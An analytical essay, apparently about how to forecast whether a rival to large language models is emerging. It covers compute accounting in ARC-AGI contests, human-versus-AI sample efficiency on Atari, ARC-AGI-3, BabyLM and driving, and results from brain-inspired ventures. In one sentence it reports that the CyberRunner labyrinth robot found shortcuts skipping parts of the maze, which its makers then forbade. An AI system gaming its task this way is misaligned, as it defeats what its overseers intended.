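Frieder's entry appears to achieve a very high score with little compute if only its use of the contest hardware is counted. With pretraining included, it used about 400 times as much compute as the Tiny Recursive Model.

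A forecaster who wants to know whether a rival can do without scaling has reason to count all of an LLM's pretraining compute toward a contest entry, even though thousands of other people use the same model for other work. The forecaster is asking whether anyone could have got the result if nobody had trained a large model first, and the number of other users doesn't affect the answer. Dividing the pretraining among users is reasonable when the question is how much compute it takes to solve another puzzle, because downloading the model requires no more pretraining and each user's share may be tiny.

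### How frontier results reach small machines

Frieder's method resembles what the best-resourced systems did a year earlier. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a solver by the company Poetiq that had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write code for each puzzle, ran and corrected the code, and combined several attempts. An earlier Poetiq system scored 54% in ARC Prize's own test, which IntuitionLabs calls the first verified result above 50%.

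| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | November 2025 | 24.03% (private) | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37.6% (semi-private) | $2.20 |
| Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% (public) | Under $8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without the contest's time limit | 2026 | 42.4% (semi-private) | $0.45 |
| Frieder's entry | December 2026 | 87.22% (semi-private) | About $0.20 |
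| Chen's entry | December 2026 | 91.25% (private) | About $0.20 |

The two 2026 contest costs assume the 2025 winner's price for a full run. In a year, a score that had needed a frontier model and several dollars per puzzle became possible for about 20 cents per puzzle. In May 2025, when Chollet and colleagues published their first results, no commercial model they tested had scored above 3%.

The contest winners may have matched the frontier models of December 2026, but scores this close to the maximum can no longer show whether they did. Price differences are still easy to see. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's run on the harder ARC-AGI-3 cost about $470 per game in September 2026.

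Several trends let small machines match old frontier results without any rival to LLMs. One is that each generation of LLMs performs better with the same compute. Flash-Next beat its 397-billion-parameter predecessor on eight of 14 tests and came within 2.6 points on the other six. It had about a third of the active parameters and a third of the training tokens, so by the formula above it needed about a ninth of the pretraining compute.

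Much of that gain came from new designs. In three-quarters of Flash-Next's layers, for example, a compact memory of fixed size replaces the transformer's usual method of looking back at every earlier token. This changes how the network works, but the Qwen team still trained it to predict a vast amount of text, so its branch on Scott Alexander's tree is close to ordinary language models.

Running a finished model is getting cheaper too. Park's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, lists the commercial version at $0.47 per million output tokens. At that price, 90,000 tokens of reasoning on a puzzle would cost about four cents. *Millie 2* (2026) describes how to run Flash-Next on phones.

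If these trends continue, AI on small machines will regularly match the previous year's frontier models, whether or not a new kind of AI is overtaking LLMs, so such a result shouldn't change a forecast.

### Counting from random parameters

A stricter form of the sign would count all the compute needed to build a system from random parameters:

total compute = training of every network in the system + training of every network whose outputs it learned from + discarded versions + the final run

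The second term matters because a network can get much of its skill from an LLM it does not contain. Flash-Next may be an example. If the Qwen team trained it partly on text its predecessor generated, its total should include the predecessor's pretraining and would be about ten times higher.

Discarded versions add little to the total compute behind a large model, but they can add a lot for a tiny network. All 189 of Nguyen and Trinh's runs, even at the chips' maximum speed, would come to about 2% of Flash-Next's pretraining compute. A team that trained a hundred versions of something like the Tiny Recursive Model and published the best one would have used about 10²³ calculations, compared with 10²¹ for the published version alone.

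A sensible rule counts an LLM if the finished system runs it or learned from its outputs, and ignores one that only helped with programming. Case and Danger, for example, had Claude's help writing the code for AlexNot. A rule that counted Claude's training against them would disqualify nearly every system built in 2026.

The choice of comparison is just as important. The strict threshold in the earlier example required less than a thousandth of the best LLM's training compute. If the best LLM took 10²⁶ calculations, the limit would be 10²³. Flash-Next, which is itself an LLM, took only about four times that to train, so the next generation of ordinary LLMs could meet the limit. It is better to compare a candidate with whichever LLM reaches the same score at the same date using the least training compute.

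Frieder's entry gives a provisional figure for ARC-AGI-2. A system that scored 85% with a hundredth of the entry's compute would use about 4 × 10²¹ calculations in total, enough to train the Tiny Recursive Model about four times. No system has come close. The margin has to be that wide because the estimate for Flash-Next could be wrong by a factor of three or more, and a single generation of LLMs can cut the compute needed by a factor of nine.

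LLMs are also getting closer to the 2 × 10²² calculations that Steven Byrnes estimates a brain-like system would need. GPT-4 took about 1,000 times that many, but Flash-Next took only about 20 times that many. A rival that needed 2 × 10²² calculations would have looked extraordinary compared with GPT-4, but it might look ordinary compared with the LLMs of 2028 unless it could also do something they could not.

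The stricter sign would miss some real transitions to a new kind of AI. If a new learning algorithm worked on top of an LLM, all of the LLM's training would count against it and it would fail the test, even if the algorithm supplied most of the ability. An ablation would be a better test in that case. The contests could also miss a rival because its inventors didn't enter. Chen won roughly $450,000 but had to publish the solution, which is a poor deal for anyone who believes they have found the successor to LLMs.

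## Agents that learn from as little experience as people

For most of the past decade, one of the clearest advantages people had over AI was that they needed less experience to learn a task. A rival to LLMs that learned as the brain does should also need little practice, so an agent that learns as fast as a person could be a sign of one. This sign has already appeared twice without a rival overtaking LLMs. In 2021 a small network played Atari games as well as a person with two hours of practice, and in 2026 an LLM mastered unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful player. Both results depended heavily on what the test counted as experience.

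### Two hours of Atari

Kaiser and colleagues introduced the Atari 100k test in 2019. An agent starts with random parameters and gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 old video games. Each action lasts four frames, and the games run at 60 frames per second, so the agent's experience of one game is

100,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 6,700 seconds

or a little under two hours. The human scores come from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about as long. Researchers put all the games on one scale with the formula

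normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the tester scored 30.5. An agent that scored 16.1 would get (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 50%.

EfficientZero (Ye and colleagues, 2021) was the first agent to outscore the human tester on average, with a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. It learns to predict how each action will change a compressed summary of the screen and what reward will follow, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves. In training, it also compares each predicted summary with a summary of the actual screen, so it can learn from every frame, even when the score doesn't change.

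EfficientZero's results varied widely between games, which the mean does not show. It scored 414 in Breakout, or 1,432% on the normalised scale, and that one game supplied 55 of the mean's 194 points. In Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring much, it scored about 97, or 0.1% on the normalised scale, while the tester scored 69,571.

Two years later, Schwarzer and colleagues reached human level without search. Their agent, BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), averaged about 105% after they set aside the highest and lowest quarters of its results. The most important change was a larger network, along with training methods that let it learn from so little play, so scaling was part of what made the agent sample-efficient. EfficientZero V2 raised the mean to 243% in 2024, and TWISTER reached 162% without search in 2025.

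A forecaster who in 2020 had chosen "human-level play after two hours of practice" as a signpost would have seen it within about a year, but LLMs still went on to dominate the field. This is one of the false alarms a forecaster needs to count to estimate a likelihood ratio.

People have an advantage in this test because they already know that ladders are for climbing and that spikes hurt. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps by redrawing a simple game to make its objects unfamiliar. Players took about two minutes to finish the original and over twenty to finish the redrawn version. An agent that starts from random parameters and matches a person at a game after two hours may therefore be the better learner, at least in that game.

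In other respects the test is easier for agents than for people. The simulated console pauses while the agent computes, and the agent can train on the same stored frames repeatedly. In 2025 Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's company, removed the first advantage with a rig that plays on a real console. A camera watches the screen and motors move the joystick, so the game continues while the agent computes, and every observation and movement is slightly delayed.

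Robots have also learned single skills quickly without a simulator. In DayDreamer (2022), a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. CyberRunner, built at ETH Zurich, steers a marble through a wooden labyrinth by turning two knobs. After about six hours of practice, it beat the best recorded human time by roughly 6%. It also found ways to skip parts of the maze, which its makers had to forbid. These results show that fast learning can work on physical robots, despite the complications of real motors and friction. But each robot learned only one task, and nothing suggests that mastering the labyrinth would have helped CyberRunner learn a second game faster.

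### Unexplained games and the people who played them

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure a broader kind of fast learning, using games that come without instructions. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that each game was new. Two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs.

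The human baseline comes from sessions in San Francisco with members of the public. *ARC-AGI-3* counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458. Participants received $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished, and could try each game only once. About ten people played each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The designers started with 414 candidate games and ended up with 135.

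ARC Prize describes the result as "100% solvable by humans", which is easy to misread. In its published data on the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The selection also favours people, because the designers revised or dropped games that people found too hard and did nothing similar for AI.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but found that a lucky early choice could set a standard that good players could not reach. The median excludes people who got stuck, so an agent that matches it is doing better than a typical participant. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester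 scored 48% on the public games.

### From below 1% to 100%

Early results suggested that scaled language models had a rival. StochasticGoose, a small image-processing network that learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen, won a preview contest in the summer of 2025. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. When the full test opened in March 2026, the best LLM scored 0.50% on a different and larger set. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the gap between people and the preview's winner showed that even systems good at fixed puzzles could not learn by themselves as people do. At the time, these results were good evidence that a new learning algorithm would be needed.

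The next table gives scores on the semi-private games. In the "standard" column, every company's model uses the same deliberately plain software, although ARC Prize changed its details during the year. In the other column, the developer's own software manages the model's memory.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Not reported |
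| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the Opus 5 score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the last three rows from Faisal. *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), from the Brazilian outlet TecStudio, reported the first perfect score on November 18, less than eight months after the benchmark's launch.

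In one run with the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run used the highest reasoning setting and scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a run on a lower setting, for which ARC Prize gives no comparison with people.

ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because a model that eventually won a game might still need far more exploration than a person. That was true of systems that mostly search by trial and error. But ARC Prize found that frontier LLMs either fail to understand a game or understand it and then play it in about as many actions as people.

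Astra's notes help explain how. It wrote down each game's objects, coordinates and rules in its own algebraic shorthand, then used them to plan. In a separate test with a more elaborate harness, it could also write and run code. It built a route-finder for a maze with guards, then added programs for combat and the guards' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Advocates of world models and symbolic systems want AI to work this way, and here an LLM did so by writing its own model of the game.

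An LLM had therefore shown a sign that might have pointed to a new kind of AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. An undisclosed learning algorithm could still have produced part of the gain, and nobody outside the company has run an ablation to check. But the announcement describes the usual stages of building an LLM, and a competitor's model led the standard ranking by December, so a secret breakthrough at one company is unlikely to explain the gain.

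The result should slightly lower a forecast of a changeover, because it removes one reason to expect a rival to win. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster had given LLMs a 30% chance of matching people's action efficiency by the end of 2026 if a changeover was under way, and a 45% chance if not. The likelihood ratio would be two-thirds, so a 10% forecast of a changeover would fall to about 7%. A forecaster who expected a changeover for other reasons, such as the cost of LLMs, should lower the forecast by less.

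### How much the harness matters

In July, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on simple-looking games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. It could still see its past moves and some short notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

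With two settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. The model's parameters stayed the same.

The Decoder reported that this beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison mixes two sets of games. OpenAI's score is for the public games, which are easier, while ARC Prize ranks models on the semi-private ones. François Chollet accepted the settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

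ARC Prize has since reported the two conditions separately. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. With OpenAI's harness, it scored 96.7% even at the setting with no reasoning effort. Its best run with OpenAI's harness cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best run with the standard one. On games it solved with both harnesses, it was also about 3.7 times faster with OpenAI's.

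The better measure of how fast the model learns depends on the comparison. For comparison with people, one reason to prefer the score from the provider's harness is that people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so an agent that loses its reasoning every turn has a handicap that no human player had. But the human testers had no scratch pad, and a model with a long written record can recall an early move far more exactly than someone who has been pressing keys for ten minutes. The standard harness remains more useful for comparing one company's model with another's.

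A harness can also contain ideas that the model would otherwise have had to discover. ARC Prize commissioned researchers to build general-purpose harnesses around a few public games, then tested them on other games. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. Few people finished bp35, but ten of the 14 who tried completed at least six of its nine levels, so the model did much worse than most of them.

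ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists many such systems. Their scores are on the public games and are mostly reported by their makers. By late July, three systems had reached 99% or more, one of them for $400. The leaderboard also includes an ARC Prize entry built with as much human help as possible. It scored 95.3% in April, when no frontier model reached 1% by itself on the hidden games. A forecaster who looked only at the high scores could have concluded about five months too early that AI had reached human-level learning. A bad harness causes the opposite error, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

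### What a count of actions leaves out

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only experience of the game itself. An LLM has already read more about mazes, keys, guards and gravity than a person could in a lifetime, and human players have years of experience of seeing and moving, and usually of playing games. The score therefore doesn't separate skill at learning from prior knowledge that makes the game easier to learn. Atari 100k controls for the agent's prior knowledge by starting it from random parameters, but this makes the comparison with people uneven because they still have theirs.

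A more specific worry is that a developer could train a model on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model invents new tasks in the style of the test, solves them, and trains on the solutions that a program confirms. After millions of such tasks, little in the real test would be unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. Hidden games that differ from the public ones make this harder, but a developer with enough computing power could generate a very wide variety of games.

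Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much practice of this kind Astra had. Some evidence suggests that the ability is more general. According to OpenAI, Astra's predecessor had already beaten a Pokémon game and completed a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But those games have sequels or resemble well-known games, and one success gives little indication of how much practice it took.

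ARC-AGI-3's games are also deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A single trial is then enough to learn what a button does. In a noisy world it isn't. If an action works about half the time, an agent that tries it n times can estimate its success rate with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

Even a perfect learner needs 100 trials to bring this down to five percentage points. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the real world is more complex. An agent or a person that learns a game in twenty moves might need thousands to learn how a crowd or a market behaves.

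Thinking between moves isn't counted either, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that running code isn't counted. An agent can therefore simulate a hundred plans and try only the best, replacing experience with computation. People do the reverse, because pressing a key takes almost no effort and thinking is tiring. The testers were also paid for finishing games, with no bonus for using few moves. Some of the gap between Astra and the median player may therefore come from people exploring by pressing keys rather than planning.

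Price is the easiest of these omissions to measure. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, which makes the model about 27 times as expensive. If people finished the hidden games as often as the public ones, each completed game would cost about $35, bonus included, and the ratio would be nearer ten. But most of a participant's fee pays for giving up an afternoon. ARC Prize also works out the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy:

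0.02 kW × 1.5 hours × $0.20 per kWh = $0.006 per session

or about 0.07 cents a game. That comparison is unfair in the other direction, because OpenAI's price covers chips, staff and profit as well as power. On any of these measures, people still learned the games more cheaply, and a rival that learned as quickly as Astra for a few cents a game would be evidence of efficiency that Astra's own result is not.

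An agent that needs exactly as many moves as a person may still have learned something different. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes this point about human-relative scores in general, since an agent and a person can behave alike without having formed the same ideas or revised the same guesses. A more direct check is to change a rule halfway through a game and count how many moves each needs to notice. A player who understood the old rule should notice the change quickly, while one who has settled into a successful routine may keep repeating it.

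Astra's parameters also stay the same after a game, so without its notes it would have to start again the next day. Retaining what was learned is the part of human learning that ARC-AGI-3 tests least, because lessons carry over from level to level but not from game to game, and sessions could last at most half an hour. Ventures trying to build sample-efficient learners mostly aim for longer-lasting learning, such as a robot that improves over months of work.

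### Language from a child's share of words

LLMs look much less efficient when the count includes pretraining. A child hears fewer than 100 million words (roughly 130 million tokens) by about age 13. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the LLM inside Frieder's contest entry, was probably trained on more than 4 trillion tokens, about 30,000 times as many.

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The text includes transcripts of speech to children, dialogue and simple books. The models are tested on grammar and general language understanding. In a typical grammar test, the model is given two nearly identical sentences, such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim", and passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability.

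Many entrants in the first year tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from simple to difficult, which mostly didn't help. Changes to the transformer and its training worked better. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned from the same text both by predicting the next token, as language models usually do, and by filling in hidden words.

The 2024 organisers also found a strong relationship between an entry's score and the compute used to train it. All the entries had the same limit on words, but some teams used bigger networks or went over the text many more times. Good results from little data can therefore come from using a lot of compute, which is a kind of scaling. In 2025 the organisers limited entries to ten passes over the text. That is still more than a child gets, since children hear most sentences once, although they also replay and practise what they hear.

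Work on ordinary pretraining has produced similar findings. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as useful as training on that much new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how well a developer could do with only 200 million tokens but unlimited computing. By combining larger networks, strong penalties against memorising the text, and pooled predictions from several models, they matched a standard method that had about five times as much data.

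Five times is a large gain for methods that need no new kind of AI. It is also tiny next to a factor of 30,000. If such gains could be multiplied, which is doubtful, it would take more than six of them to close the gap:

5.17⁶ ≈ 19,000

The factor of 30,000 exaggerates how much worse LLMs are at learning, though. Most of those trillions of tokens cover law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old has mastered. A child also learns from seeing, touching and getting responses from people, which a word count leaves out. A system that matched a teenager's language from 100 million words of text alone would therefore have done something harder than the teenager did.

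This makes data-limited training a better place to look for a non-scaling method than ARC-AGI-3. Every entrant starts from random parameters and learns from the same small supply of data, so differences in results are more likely to come from the learning algorithm. So far the leading methods have been improved transformers. If something other than a transformer suddenly achieved a hundredfold gain at equal compute, scaling would be very hard to defend as the explanation. But a brain-like system might do badly here if it needed to see and act to learn what words mean. In that case, its absence from the BabyLM rankings would be weak evidence that it did not exist.

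### Fifty hours at the wheel

Driving is the usual example of how little practice people need. Florida's 50 hours of supervised driving come to 1,500 miles, assuming an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's 200 million real-world miles are over 130,000 times that, not counting simulated miles.

Part of that ratio has nothing to do with learning speed. Waymo's total keeps rising because its cars carry passengers, and it would rise even if the system had stopped learning years ago. A fair comparison would use the mileage at which the system first drove as well as a newly licensed person, which a running total doesn't show. The standards also differ, because a new driver can pass the test with a lot still to learn, while a company that runs thousands of driverless cars has to deal with situations that any one driver might meet once in a lifetime.

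The learner's 50 hours leave out even more, because by 16 a person has spent close to 90,000 waking hours learning to see, judge distances and predict what other people will do, many of them in the passenger seat. Evolution contributed something before that. According to Transformer, babies only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. A network with random parameters starts with neither advantage, so comparing its training time with the learner's 50 hours is unfair.

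Counting all those hours narrows the gap but does not remove it, because 200 million miles at 30 miles an hour is 6.7 million hours, about 75 times the waking life of a 16-year-old. A 16-year-old can also cook, argue and write an essay, and will learn to drive a van in an afternoon. An artificial driver that learned with 50 hours of practice would be strong evidence of something new only if its makers said what it had learned beforehand. If they started from a model trained on millions of hours of other people's driving videos, the 50 hours would cover only its fine-tuning.

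### What a fair test would control

The four comparisons each start the clock at a different point:

| Comparison | AI starts from | Experience counted | Experience or effort not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | Random parameters | About two hours of play per game | Repeated training on stored play; everything the human tester already knew |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A trained LLM | Moves in the game | Pretraining; practice on similar games; thinking between moves |
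| BabyLM | Random parameters | Words of text | Some of the compute; what a child sees and does |
| Driving | Varies | Miles or hours on the road | Simulated miles; a learner's first 16 years |

The right way to measure an agent's experience depends on the purpose. An employer who wants an assistant that picks up a new job quickly can take Astra's result at face value, because it doesn't matter to them how much the assistant read beforehand. A forecaster who wants to know whether a better learning algorithm exists has to take that reading into account.

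The cleanest test would give a conventional LLM and the new system the same pretraining data and compute, then have both learn tasks written after their training ended. If the new system needed a tenth as many actions to reach the same skill, the difference would have to come from how it learns. A developer that refused to train a conventional model for comparison could at least disclose the data and compute its own system used, including any outputs from other models it learned from.

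The tasks should include some chance and time pressure, so that neither a single trial nor unlimited thinking between moves is enough. Both systems should have the same memory and tools, and their software should contain no advice about the tasks. People taking the test should be rewarded for using few actions, and the results should include those who give up. The researchers would then test everyone again a week later to see whether they retained what they learned, as a person does after learning to ride a bicycle. An LLM's parameters do not change when it learns a game during the test.

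Such a test would also help researchers avoid missing a rival to LLMs. A new system with little prior experience could lose badly to Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where scores depend heavily on what the player already knows, even if it learns faster from any given starting point. Comparing their learning curves rather than their final scores would reveal this. The developers of a promising new method might therefore do better to publish how its skill grows with each hour of practice than to enter it in a ranking that LLMs already lead.

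## Results from brain-inspired and other alternative AI ventures

Three companies that want to replace LLMs raised about $1 billion each in 2026. None has yet publicly shown a system that rivals an LLM at general work, and some ventures called "brain-inspired" use little neuroscience. A forecaster waiting for quick results from such ventures has to decide which ones to include and what would qualify as a result.

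### Ventures that build on neuroscience

Of these ventures, the Astera Institute relies most heavily on neuroscience. Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years to a programme under Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects. Two months later, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion over the next decade to the search for brain-inspired general AI in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. The two sums may overlap. Astera is betting that studying real brains will reveal learning algorithms that need no more power than a light bulb.

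One of George's earlier systems looked like an early success for brain-inspired AI but turned out to be another false alarm. In 2017 his company, Vicarious, published a network modelled on part of the visual cortex that could read the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. On one text-reading test it beat a deep neural network while using 300 times less training data. The transformer appeared the same year and went on to dominate the field, while Vicarious turned to robotics and became part of Alphabet in 2022.

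The Thousand Brains Project is a small non-profit, partly funded by the Gates Foundation. It grew out of Numenta, a company that George and the computer designer Jeff Hawkins helped found. Hawkins believes that each of the neocortex's many similar columns learns its own models of objects as a sense organ moves over them. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes these principles as fundamentally different from those of deep learning. The project calls its first working system Monty.

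VERSES is a publicly traded company whose chief scientist is the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Its approach, active inference, treats the brain as a machine that constantly predicts what it will sense and acts partly to reduce its own uncertainty. VERSES (2025) announced AXIOM, a game-playing system, as a "digital brain". It also sells a business product named Genius.

### Ventures that mainly reject LLM scaling

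Yann LeCun's AMI Labs falls between the two groups, because its design is only loosely modelled on the brain and it bets mainly on world models. IBM puts AMI's funding at $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. AMI raised this without any plans to earn revenue.

David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is betting on reinforcement learning without human data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest first funding round. Sovereign AI, the British government's investment fund, also backed it (Sovereign AI, 2026). Ineffable has no product. According to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, it will train its systems on Nvidia's newest chips, supplied by Google. So its systems could overtake LLMs while still depending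 on scaling.

Flapping Airplanes wants to cut the data a model needs. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, and it may abandon gradient descent, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Comparing a 13-year-old's roughly 130 million tokens with the 13 trillion used to train a model gives the lower figure, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the company raised $1 billion in October at four times its January value.

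François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded both Ndea and ARC Prize. Ndea combines deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits some examples. In a company description reproduced on the job board Zero G Talent, the founders call the two equally important and compare program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012. They say every frontier lab is starting to explore program synthesis, but mostly as a small component. If Ndea succeeds, those labs will be well placed to copy its approach.

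Unreasonable Labs, the smallest of the companies, combines an LLM with a graph of concepts that can change after training. Its co-founder Yuan Cao compares an LLM to a net. He told Transformer that more data and parameters make the mesh finer but always leave some small holes, and he thinks truly new ideas are among the things that slip through.

| Venture | Technical bet | Reported funding | Published results by late 2026 |
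|---|---|---|---|
| Astera | Algorithms found by studying brains | Over $1 billion across a decade | None known from the new AI programme |
| Thousand Brains Project | Many copies of a column that learns by moving | Partly the Gates Foundation | Monty recognises household objects |
| VERSES | Active inference | Public share sales | AXIOM learns simple games |
| AMI Labs | World models that predict summaries | $1.03 billion | Research by LeCun and academic partners |
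| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion | None known |
| Flapping Airplanes | New, data-efficient training methods | $180 million, then $1 billion | None known |
| Ndea | Program synthesis with deep learning | Not reported | None known |
| Unreasonable Labs | An LLM with a changing graph of concepts | $13.5 million | A lattice design |

Only three of these bets come with a published system detailed enough to take apart.

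### AXIOM and its ten games

AXIOM learns to play simple video games from the picture on the screen. It first groups pixels into objects by colour and position. It then explains each object's movement with a small library of linear rules:

next state = D × current state + b

where the state includes the object's position and speed, and each rule has its own D and b. One rule might keep a ball moving in a straight line, and another might reverse it. A further part of the model learns when each rule applies, for example that the ball reverses when it is close to a wall. If no existing rule fits what has just happened, AXIOM adds one, sometimes after a single event. From time to time it merges rules that turn out to be duplicates. It uses no gradient descent. To choose a move, it simulates several plans and favours those that promise reward or would teach it something.

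AXIOM's developers compared it with the Atari agent BBF and with DreamerV3, a world-model agent whose lead developer worked at Google DeepMind. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 moves per game, a tenth of the Atari 100k limit. AXIOM matched or beat both, using roughly a million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Investor presentation summary* reports that a consultancy, Soothsayer Analytics, validated the system and found that it played 60% better and learned seven times faster.

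But VERSES wrote the ten games, and they suit AXIOM extremely well. Their objects are plain coloured shapes that mostly move in straight lines and change course when they touch. AXIOM was built on the assumption that the world is made of such objects, while its rivals have to learn this from the pixels. Its developers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand. They left Atari and Minecraft for future work, though DreamerV3 had already learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft. AXIOM's performance could also drop when a game's colours changed halfway through, because it treated the recoloured objects as new kinds and had to learn their behaviour again.

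A validation on the same games can confirm the scores, but it can't show how AXIOM would do on games VERSES did not design. Atari 100k would be a natural next test, since BBF and many other agents already have scores on its 26 games.

### Monty and the household objects

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on recognising 77 household objects and identifying their orientation. Monty moves a sensor over each object, receiving only a small patch of colour and depth at a time, along with the sensor's position.

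Monty learns an object by storing what it senses at each location, which produces a three-dimensional map. It recognises an object by keeping a list of hypotheses, such as "a mug, upside down, touched on the handle". Each new observation adds evidence to the hypotheses that predicted it and takes evidence away from the others. Monty can then move the sensor to wherever the predictions of its two leading hypotheses differ most. Several modules with separate sensors can vote, which shortens the search.

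Monty learned the objects with many thousands of times fewer calculations than a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to images. It also learned new objects without forgetting the old ones, because each object has its own map. Ordinary networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they train only on new examples.

That solution is easier for 77 mugs, tools and boxes than for open-ended knowledge. The test objects were rigid, motionless and shown one at a time in a simulator, which gave Monty the exact position of its sensor. Objects with similar shapes were harder to tell apart. Leadholm and colleagues describe the system as at an early stage. When the team took questions for Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people asked how large Monty had ever been and how it would reach abstract thought and planning. These questions matter for forecasting too, because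 efficient object recognition is compatible with almost any answer to them.

The Thousand Brains Project publishes Monty's code and reruns its own benchmarks whenever it changes how the system works. Outsiders can therefore check its claims, which they can't do for most of the better-funded ventures.

### LeWorldModel and the problem of collapse

LeCun's world models use a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). One example, LeWorldModel, from March 2026, has about 15 million parameters. LeCun developed it with Lucas Maes and collaborators at Meta and the Canadian institute Mila, so it is not purely a product of AMI Labs.

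Raw video frames go in, together with the action the agent took after each frame. An encoder turns every frame into a short list of numbers, its code. A predictor takes the code for one frame and the action, and guesses the code for the next. Training minimises two terms:

loss = (predicted code − actual code)² + λ × (penalty for badly spread codes)

The second term prevents collapse, a failure in which the encoder gives every frame the same code. The predictor is then always right, but the model has learned nothing. The term is a penalty, weighted by λ, that forces the codes to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, so they have to carry information about the scene. Earlier JEPA models needed more complicated methods to prevent collapse.

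To plan, the agent encodes a picture of its goal and searches for a series of actions whose predicted outcome has a similar encoding, without generating the intermediate frames. The news site French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel plans 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained image networks. Its article *V-JEPA 2.1* describes LeWorldModel as competitive with those larger systems on simple control tasks but behind them in visually complex 3D scenes. LeWorldModel's prediction error jumps when an object teleports, which suggests that it has learned some basic physics.

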